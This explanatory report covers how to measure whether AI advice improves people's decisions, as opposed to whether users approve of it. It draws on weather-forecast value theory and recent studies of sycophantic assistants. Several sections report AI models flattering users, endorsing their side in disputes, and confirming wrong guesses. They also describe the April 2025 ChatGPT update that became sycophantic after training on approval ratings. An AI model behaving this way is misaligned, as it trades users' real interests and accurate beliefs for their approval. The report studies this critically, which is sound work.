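# Measuring whether AI advice improves decisions instead of whether users approve of it

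## What decision value is and how it differs from approval and accuracy

The decision value of advice is how much it raises the expected payoff of a person's decisions. Meteorologists, economists and medical researchers have methods for measuring it because they needed to know what information is worth to the people who act on it. Companies that build AI assistants rely heavily on approval, which is any sign that a user liked the advice, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating, a preference for one answer over another, or a return visit.

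An AI assistant's answer can be accurate and well liked without improving a decision. Suppose a woman has found a used car she likes. She gives its service history to an AI assistant and asks about the gearbox. The assistant replies, clearly and correctly, that a late oil change puts the chance of a fault at 25 percent, compared with the usual 20 percent for that model. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and buys the car, but she would have bought it anyway, so the answer had no value for that decision.

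Accuracy here means agreement between the advice and what is true or later happens. An evaluator can check it without knowing anything about the user. Measuring decision value also requires a payoff and a comparison condition. The payoff is how good the result of an action is for the person deciding, in money or another stated unit. The comparison condition is what the person would have used without the advice, such as their own judgment, a search engine, or a knowledgeable relative. Decision value is the expected payoff of deciding with the advice minus the expected payoff of deciding in the comparison condition, where expected payoff is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

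Advice can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the assistant had put the chance of a fault at 80 percent when it was really 50, the answer would have been inaccurate but would still have steered the woman away from a car she should not buy. She might also have resented the advice. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026) reports that people in a Microsoft Research experiment wrote better essays with an assistant that made them work first, but rated it less helpful.

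### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three things that people mean when they call a forecast good.

Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own best judgment. A forecaster who thinks rain is likely but announces a dry day to please the organizers of a fair has issued an inconsistent forecast, even if the day stays dry. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened. Value is the added benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

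The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, gives two examples in which a forecast's quality differs from its value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because everyone already expects clear skies. In the second example, a computer model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but a forecaster writing the region's public bulletin might find it very useful.

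Quality also has several dimensions. The working group lists nine attributes that Murphy described, including accuracy and skill. Skill is the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, such as the long-run average, which removes the credit a forecaster would otherwise get for easy weather. Like decision value, skill requires a comparison, but it counts errors without considering their consequences. This is one reason better scores do not always lead to better decisions. Murphy reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not even rise steadily with quality if quality is treated as a single dimension.

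Consistency affects both quality and value. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's view that leaving out uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally causes the greatest loss of quality and value. A flat "yes" or "no" forecast loses value because it leads to the same choice for users who should act at different probabilities. Someone who faces a ruinous loss and has a cheap precaution available should act on a small chance of bad weather, while someone with an expensive precaution and little to lose should wait until bad weather is nearly certain.

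In Murphy's scheme, an evaluator can measure quality with only a record of forecasts and outcomes. Consistency depends on the forecaster's private judgment, so outsiders cannot check it directly. Value depends on what users do with a forecast and what they gain as a result. Almost thirty years after Murphy's essay, *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) observed that the forecasting field still had no standard procedure for evaluating economic impact.

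Approval is not one of Murphy's three types of forecast goodness, but it is probably most closely connected to consistency. A sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness, looks much like the forecaster who promises the fair a dry day.

### How approval enters the making of an assistant

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text and then adjust it to behave as an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which developers train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as the reward when they train the assistant. Newer methods add synthetic text written to match a specification of good behavior, but human feedback is still central. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the preference data capture what people prefer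 in the short term. A rater who compares two answers about a gearbox does not see whether the gearbox later fails.

Ordinary users' reactions can also serve as a training reward. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They chose the heart partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When they gave predicted hearts a substantial weight in training, hearts in a live test rose by 28 percent, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Some over-trained versions ended replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The helpfulness score came from a model of which answers expert annotators preferred, so the trade-off was between users' approval and annotators'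 approval, and neither measure recorded what users went on to do.

User approval can affect both how a model is trained and whether a company releases it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like the answers among its training rewards, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety. It also describes a later check, a small A/B test that gives some users the new model and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT added a training reward based on thumbs data. Test users liked the new model, and OpenAI launched it despite some expert testers' doubts, but began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. Training on approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so a test based on approval was poorly suited to detecting it.

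Usage is an indirect sign of approval. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They selected training examples by predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and they judged new versions by engagement over seven days. Engagement is at least close to the purpose of a character meant to entertain, but a good answer from an adviser may end the conversation. OpenAI partly accounts for this in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for, though it also watches whether they return. People do return to advice that helped them, but they may also return to advice that was pleasant and changed nothing.

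These signals are still worth collecting. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and people also ask questions for reasons unrelated to a decision. But decision value compares the payoff with the advice to the payoff without it, and none of these signals measures those payoffs.

### Beliefs, payoffs and a worked example

Advice affects a decision by changing what a person believes. Before the woman asked about the car, she believed it had a 20 percent chance of a gearbox fault. This prior belief matched the base rate, which is the chance of a fault when nothing else is known about the car. The advice raised her estimate to 25 percent, which was her posterior belief.

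Suppose buying a sound car would leave her $1,000 better off than walking away, and buying a faulty one would leave her $2,000 worse off. With a 20 percent chance of a fault, buying has an expected payoff of $400 (0.8 × $1,000 minus 0.2 × $2,000). At 25 percent, it is $250. Both are more than the zero she gets by walking away, so the shift in belief doesn't change what she should do. Walking away is better only if the chance of a fault is above one in three.

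The assistant may still be useful to car buyers, because it might have given a different answer about a different car. An evaluator has to average over all the answers it could give. Suppose 100 buyers with the same payoffs each look at a different car, and 20 of the cars are faulty. All 100 buy without advice, but with advice they reject any car the assistant flags as faulty.

| Advice | Cars flagged | Faulty cars among those flagged | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Average payoff per buyer | Decision value per buyer |
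|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $400 | – |
| Calls every car sound | 0 | 0 | 80 | $400 | $0 |
| Flags 25 cars | 25 | 15 | 85 | $600 | $200 |
| Flags 45 cars | 45 | 20 | 75 | $550 | $150 |

Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant about a car they have chosen, and 20 of the cars are faulty. An assistant that calls every car sound is right 80 times, but its advice has no decision value. An assistant that flags 45 cars catches all 20 faulty ones but raises 25 false alarms, so it is right only 75 times. Its advice is still more valuable, because a missed fault costs a buyer twice as much as a missed bargain. Similarly, missed fog can cost an airport so much that it makes sense to deliberately forecast fog too often. Users might well approve more of the first assistant, because it tells all of them that they have chosen well.

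These figures would be different for other buyers. A mechanic who can fix a gearbox cheaply might lose only $500 on a faulty car. In the third row, 60 percent of the 25 flagged cars are faulty, but the mechanic's expected payoff from buying one is still $100. The mechanic should therefore buy every car, flagged or not, so the advice worth $200 to the other buyers is worth nothing to the mechanic.

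Daniel Wilks writes in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that forecasts have positive economic value only if the best action given the forecast sometimes differs from what the user would do by default. He quotes a later remark of Murphy's that "weather forecasts possess no intrinsic value in an economic sense." A forecast's value depends on the actions open to the user, the payoff of each action in each event, the information the user would otherwise have had, and the quality of the forecast. The available actions are easy to overlook, but even a perfect diagnosis of the gearbox has no value for the purchase once the buyer has signed a contract she cannot get out of.

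### Potential and realized value

The $200 in the table is a potential value, the decision value the advice would have if buyers used it as well as possible. They would heed every warning and not be put off by anything else the assistant told them. Wilks also calculates potential value. He works out what a rational user should do with a forecast, and he says explicitly that his calculations do not describe how people actually use one.

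Realized value is the decision value of advice as people actually use it. It depends on reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the advice. If buyers follow only half of the warnings, chosen at random, the $200 falls to $100. If a long list of caveats scares them out of buying any car, flagged or not, their average payoff drops to zero, which is $400 worse than having no assistant. Potential value cannot be negative, because an ideal user would ignore advice that did not help.

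Using advice well also requires knowing how far to trust it, and that requires a track record. Wilks recounts that in the mid-1960s, before seeing any results from the US Weather Bureau's new rain probabilities, the meteorologist Edward Epstein thought a stated 50 percent might quite plausibly mean a true chance anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Decades of checked forecasts have since made it reasonable to take such numbers at face value. Someone asking an AI assistant about a gearbox, a lease or a job offer seldom has a comparable record.

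Better advice therefore does not guarantee better decisions. *Wind Energy* (2013) found it unclear how improvements in the quality of wind power forecasts would translate into value for decision makers, especially if they used the forecasts suboptimally. Measuring potential and realized value separately helps locate the problem. Low potential value means the advice contains too little information that could change this decision. If potential value is high but realized value is low, the problem is more likely to be how the assistant presents the advice or how people respond to it.

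### The order of work

An evaluation starts by specifying who is choosing, between which actions, with what payoffs, and what they would rely on without the assistant. The evaluator can then compute potential value from a record of advice and outcomes, using the cost-loss method for yes-or-no choices or the value-of-information method for choices with more options. This takes fairly little work and gives an upper limit on the benefit, because it measures what an ideal user would gain. If that is almost nothing, there is little reason to run a trial.

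If the largest possible improvement in decisions is big enough to matter, the next step is a controlled experiment to measure how much of it users achieve. A field trial follows, in which people make their own decisions and experience the consequences. This is the slowest and most expensive step, but it comes closest to what NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* calls arguably the ultimate measure of a forecast's utility, the economic benefit of its actual use in daily decisions. The developer can then use the result to choose between assistants or train a better one.

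## Why users approve of advice that does not help them

Users often approve of unhelpful advice because they judge it before they know how the decision turned out. They also tend to treat agreement with their own view as a sign of a good adviser, and they value comfort as well as guidance. An assistant trained on users' ratings learns to supply more of whatever raised those ratings.

### Ratings come before outcomes

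The woman who asked about the gearbox could give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds of reading it. At that point, she could judge only whether it was clear and polite and matched what she hoped to hear. If the gearbox failed a year later, she would probably not go back and change her rating.

Asking her later would help less than one might expect, because if the assistant warns her against the car and she doesn't buy it, she never learns whether that gearbox would have failed. If she hears that someone else bought the car and it runs well, she may blame the assistant for the warning even though it was reasonable at the time, much as farmers lose trust in a forecaster after a false alarm.

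The best evidence on ratings before and after people act comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues had Claude screen 1.5 million conversations for signs that an exchange could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential." Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

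To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Exchanges with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average exchange. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then coming back to talk about it. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average in conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs. This is consistent with people rating advice lower once they see its results. But the method partly produces this result, because the signs the researchers looked for often included regret, such as "it wasn't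 me," and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

People who had adopted a false belief and appeared to have acted on it were the exception, and still gave more thumbs-ups than average. In the wider set of conversations, some people in this position had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept believing it. A later rating can therefore reveal a mistake or a bad outcome only if the user has recognized it.

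These data are also limited because only some users rate their conversations, and they tend to do so when an exchange was unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone who has spent an hour discussing a breakup might give a high rating to any assistant that stayed on the subject. The correlation is real, but it does not prove that users liked the part of the advice that put them at risk.

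### Agreement looks like quality

Economists studying newspapers have explained this kind of approval. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) consider a reader who does not know how good a news source is. A good source is right more often than a bad one, and the reader thinks her own beliefs are probably right, so it is reasonable for her to think better of a source that agrees with her. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, slanted news can arise this way even if readers have no particular desire to see their beliefs confirmed.

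The same reasoning applies to the gearbox. Say the woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the car is sound, and that the assistant is equally likely to be an expert, which gives the right verdict 95 percent of the time, or a guesser, which says "sound" or "faulty" at random. An expert would have a 77 percent chance of calling this car sound (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), while a guesser would have a 50 percent chance. If the assistant calls the car sound, she should raise her estimate that it is an expert from 50 percent to 61 percent (0.77 ÷ 1.27). If it calls the car faulty, she should lower that estimate to 32 percent (0.23 ÷ 0.73).

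She reasoned correctly in both cases. But a developer who wanted her approval, and knew she would never learn the truth about the gearbox, would do best with an assistant that described every car as sound.

The incentive changes if she does learn the truth. Once she knows the gearbox is faulty, she should put the probability that the assistant is an expert at 66 percent if it warned her and only 9 percent if it reassured her. This is why Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence of what is true. People get that evidence the next day for a rain forecast, but may never get it for advice about whether to apologize to a sister. The model also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and that bias can arise even when it leaves everyone worse off.

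*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when AI agrees with them in personal disputes. The researchers first found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

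The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior.

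In the live chats, people whose AI took their side felt about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than people whose AI disapproved. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where the sense of being right rose by 43 to 62 percent and willingness to make amends fell by 21 to 28 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those whose AI had disapproved apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose AI had taken their side.

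Participants nevertheless preferred the AI that agreed with them. They rated the quality of its answers 9 to 15 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. Many described it as "objective," "fair" or "honest," which fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's account that people treat agreement as evidence of quality.

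In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same words lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the words affected their judgment just as much. Users who give bad advice a low rating may therefore still be influenced by it.

The experiments measured intentions, so they could not show whether an apology would have gone well. For the imagined disputes, the researchers chose cases in which the forum had found the person at fault, so by that standard, agreeing with the person was bad advice. The live chats had no such verdict, and some of the people who came away more convinced that they were right may have been correct.

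### Agreement can arrive as evidence

Users can discount praise if they suspect flattery, but it is harder for them to discount true facts that someone has selected to fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfectly logical user can be misled this way.

In their model, a user sees some initial evidence, d₀, settles on a hypothesis, h*, and tells the AI what it is. An unbiased AI would reply with new examples drawn from the world as it is, and over many exchanges her beliefs would approach the truth. A sycophantic AI instead draws its examples from the world as it would be if h* were true. If the user treats these examples as independent evidence, she will grow more confident in h*, whether or not it is correct.

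Across many such users, the exchange produces no progress at all. If people choose each hypothesis as often as the initial evidence warrants, their average belief in any hypothesis h after seeing the AI's example, d₁, is the same as before:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Some users happen to start with the right hypothesis and others with a wrong one. The AI makes all of them more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

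The researchers tested this idea with 557 people and a number puzzle. Everyone first saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people can easily settle on a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two." Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how confident they were in it, and between rounds an AI showed them another sequence. Every group worked with the same OpenAI model, but the model's instructions differed between groups.

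| What the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the AI chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The AI without special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. About 94 percent of the people who used it ended with the wrong rule, yet the group became more confident on average. People who saw random sequences became much less confident, which was justified for most of them because about 70 percent still had the wrong rule.

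A fifth group used an AI that was told to praise the user's thinking but not which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so open flattery did not produce the worst result.

The puzzle was abstract, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group than out of the others, which makes the comparison less reliable, though the gap in discovery rates is large. Batista and Griffiths did not report how much people liked each AI, but someone who leaves a conversation more confident in their view has an obvious reason to think it went well.

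### Comfort

A person who has quarreled with her sister may ask an assistant whether she behaved badly, mainly wanting to hear that she is not a terrible person. If the answer reassures her, her thumbs-up is sincere because she got something she wanted, but it does not show whether she should apologize.

People seem to take neutrality as a lack of respect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary assistant (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). People exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, so conversation length would not have revealed these differences.

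It is hard to tell from users' ratings how much of their approval comes from comfort and how much from treating agreement as a sign of quality. Evaluators should treat the two differently. Comfort is a real benefit, and an evaluator can include it in the payoff if the user wants it. But the evaluator should measure it separately from decision quality, because a single rating can be high when the conversation was pleasant even if the decision was bad.

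### Training on ratings

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in an assistant. If raters compare two equally good answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, a preference model trained on their choices will score agreement slightly higher. An assistant trained only to get the highest score will do best by agreeing every time, rather than 55 percent of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

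*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then makes the assistant more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's ratings. The paper also notes that most earlier evidence was observational. Researchers could see that some kinds of sycophancy increased after this training, but often could not tell whether the reward, the training algorithm or the combination was responsible.

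Amplification does not always happen. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, for example by asking for a verdict on a moral question that the user should settle personally. Claude produced 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the answer it scored highest from smaller or larger groups of them. Picking from a larger group imitates stronger training, so a preference model that favored disempowering answers would have chosen them more often as the groups grew.

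The share of disempowering answers stayed roughly level. The preference model therefore did not favor these answers as strongly as users' raw thumbs-ups would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025 shows what can happen when thumbs-up data are used directly in a model's training reward. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

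According to OpenAI's early assessment, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

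OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy the thumbs data caused. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when people come to regret what they did, but it would not identify the users in Anthropic's data who acted on false beliefs and remained pleased with the advice.

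### A result in the other direction

None of these findings shows that people decide worse with a sycophantic assistant than with no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that comparison and found that ordinary AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though it was sycophantic.

The experiment involved 1,510 people and 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, or choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected how much money participants or others received. Each person faced ten of them. They read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either chose immediately or first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes.

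The chatbot came in two versions. The researchers designed the first to resemble a consumer product such as ChatGPT. They gave the second the same instructions, plus one telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them favored the user's side. The researchers' chatbot was somewhat more sycophantic than most.

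To measure the effect on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned toward a high choice, such as giving the stranger a lot, with people who leaned toward a low one. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much choices varied among people who did not use the chatbot. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103. This narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.216, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without the chatbot.

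The estimates pointed in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was a question about how much people would pay for coffee, where the chatbot seemed to push them further apart, though that result was only borderline statistically significant. Few specialists had expected the overall pattern. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

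Moving away from a first impression is not always an improvement, since the first impression may have been right. Seven tasks with correct answers provide better evidence. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but measurable gain.

For the other tasks, the researchers point out that people became more certain they had made the best choice for themselves. That is much weaker evidence of a better decision, because people in the number puzzle also became more certain while holding on to the wrong rule. Conlon and Schwardmann's own results are another reason for caution, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

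People rated the more sycophantic version of the chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that users wanted more flattery than they were already getting.

### How the findings fit together

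Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved. Batista and Griffiths compared a confirming AI with examples drawn from the true rule. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no AI advice.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it stopped drawing people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the two groups was about 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot, and nearly the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people in the same direction in the other experiments. The ordinary chatbot probably helped because it also supplied information that pushed the other way, and this had a stronger effect than its sycophancy.

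The content of the answers differed too. Although Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot favored the user's side, about 38 percent of the considerations it raised did not. The balance of arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than flattery did. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. In the number puzzle, the confirming AI left out the sequences that would have exposed a wrong guess. An agreeable answer can probably still improve a decision if it mentions something important that the user had overlooked.

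Sycophancy could also do more harm in decisions that touch on a person's identity or self-image, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge. They found similar effects in moral and nonmoral tasks, but their moral task, sharing $3 with a stranger, is not much like deciding whether one has wronged a friend.

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred agreement to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not prefer extra sycophancy to the usual amount. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found both patterns. Participants rated the objective assistant below the ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary assistant and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. These findings are compatible because users may rate an assistant lower for being less agreeable than they are used to without rating it higher for being more agreeable. In that case, a developer would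 gain little approval by adding flattery but could lose approval by removing it.

A stronger test would randomly assign people facing a real personal conflict to no AI, an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one. Researchers would then find out what each person did and how it turned out. None of these experiments did all of that.

Without such a test, an evaluator who finds sycophancy in an assistant's answers cannot infer that it does harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot agreed with people and flattered them in every kind of task. Someone who read only the transcripts would probably have made the same wrong prediction as most of the experts.

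## Specifying the decision, the payoffs and the comparison

Before measuring the value of advice, an evaluator has to write down the actions the person can take, the relevant uncertain states of the world, the payoff of each action in each state, what the person already knows, and the comparison condition. The example below shows how this might look for a grower deciding on a spring evening whether to protect an orchard from frost.

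| Item | The grower's decision |
|---|---|
| Actions | Run the heaters tonight, or leave them off |
| Uncertain states | The orchard gets cold enough to damage the blossom, or it does not |
| Payoffs | Heaters on: −$2,000 in any weather. Heaters off: −$10,000 with frost, $0 without |
| What the grower already knows | Damaging frost comes on about 10 nights in 100 at this time of year |
| Comparison condition | No forecast, only that base rate |

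Small changes to any row can change the right decision. If the grower can check the thermometer again at midnight, waiting is a third action. "Frost" has to mean frost in the orchard, because the nearest weather station may be several degrees warmer. The payoffs assume that the heaters save the whole crop. If they save only half, a frosty night with the heaters on costs $7,000.

### What goes wrong when an item is missing

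Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can fault a person's choice only if the person had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. They define the best action as the action a with the highest expected payoff:

Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

Here θ is a possible state, q(θ) is its probability once the person has taken the advice into account, and S(a, θ) is the payoff of action a in that state. Without both the probabilities and the payoffs, there is no best action to compare the person's choice with.

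One of their examples is an experiment in which people use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book flights. Suppose a participant gains $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and loses $1 for booking a late one. Turning down a punctual flight costs $0.50, and turning down a late one earns $0.80. Booking is the better choice if the chance of a delay is below about 36 percent. If the only payoff is instead a $0.50 loss for either kind of mistake, the cutoff is 50 percent. Someone who turns down a flight with a 40 percent chance of delay is therefore right under the first set of payoffs and wrong under the second.

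The base rate matters just as much. In a version of the experiment that Hullman and colleagues criticize, participants are told that the AI is 80 percent accurate but not how often flights run late. If half of all flights run late, and the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, its warnings are correct 80 percent of the time. If only one flight in ten runs late, they are correct just 31 percent of the time, and a participant facing the $0.50 penalties should usually book anyway. The researchers in the example conclude that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, but the participants couldn't have known how much to rely on it.

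Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that participants could not know for certain, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of those 39, only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one version of the experiment, and only 7 clearly scored decisions by the same rule they had used to reward participants.

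A poorly specified experiment can still be useful. If researchers randomly assign some people to receive AI advice and those people give more correct answers than the rest, the AI caused the improvement. The researchers can't conclude that the people without the AI were deciding badly, but an evaluator measuring decision value needs only the difference between the groups. However, the result holds only for the payoffs used in the scoring, and participants who had to guess those payoffs may have been pursuing a different goal.

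A full specification also helps explain a disappointing result. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways to lose payoff, each of which needs a different remedy: starting from the wrong prior belief, misreading the advice, adjusting the belief by the wrong amount, and choosing the wrong action for the resulting belief.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

An evaluator should score a choice by its expected payoff given what the person could have known, because the result also reflects luck. If the chance of frost tonight is 3 percent, leaving the heaters off costs the grower $300 on average and running them costs $2,000, so leaving them off is the right decision even if the crop freezes. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about someone who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry.

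"Could have known" should include facts that were easy to get. If an assistant recommends a car without asking its mileage, the buyer may have chosen sensibly given what she heard, but the assistant still failed her.

Medical researchers can score decisions this way by having experts agree on the right action in advance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had three doctors write ten scenarios and agree unanimously on what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. A participant who chose staying home for a patient with signs of a brain hemorrhage would be wrong even if the patient would have survived.

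When nobody can put a defensible probability on the states, or the advice may have effects the evaluator did not foresee, the evaluator has to use realized outcomes instead. It can take a great many decisions for luck to even out. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI assistance. Among 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher odds. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and more if it randomized clinicians instead of patients.

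### Choosing the comparison condition

The value of advice depends on what it replaces. Among the 100 car buyers described earlier, the average payoff was $400 if they bought every car, and the assistant that flagged 25 cars raised it to $600. Suppose each buyer has a friend who would spot half of the faulty cars and raise no false alarms. The friend's advice would also bring the average payoff to $600, so the assistant adds nothing for buyers who would otherwise have asked the friend. If the assistant replaces an older model that flagged 45 cars, it raises the average payoff by $50.

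Experiments on political knowledge show the same effect. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. People's beliefs became more accurate on the topics they researched than on the other two, so the chatbots look useful compared with no research. The chatbots had no measurable advantage over search except speed, with people taking about 18 minutes instead of 20. In the United States, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

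Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. About 43 percent of all participants' answers named the right course of action, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People with an AI model did no better on this than the control group, and they were less likely to identify a relevant medical condition. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, so the result may not hold for current ones. The control group is still a good choice, because comparing against it shows whether people would gain by switching to the AI.

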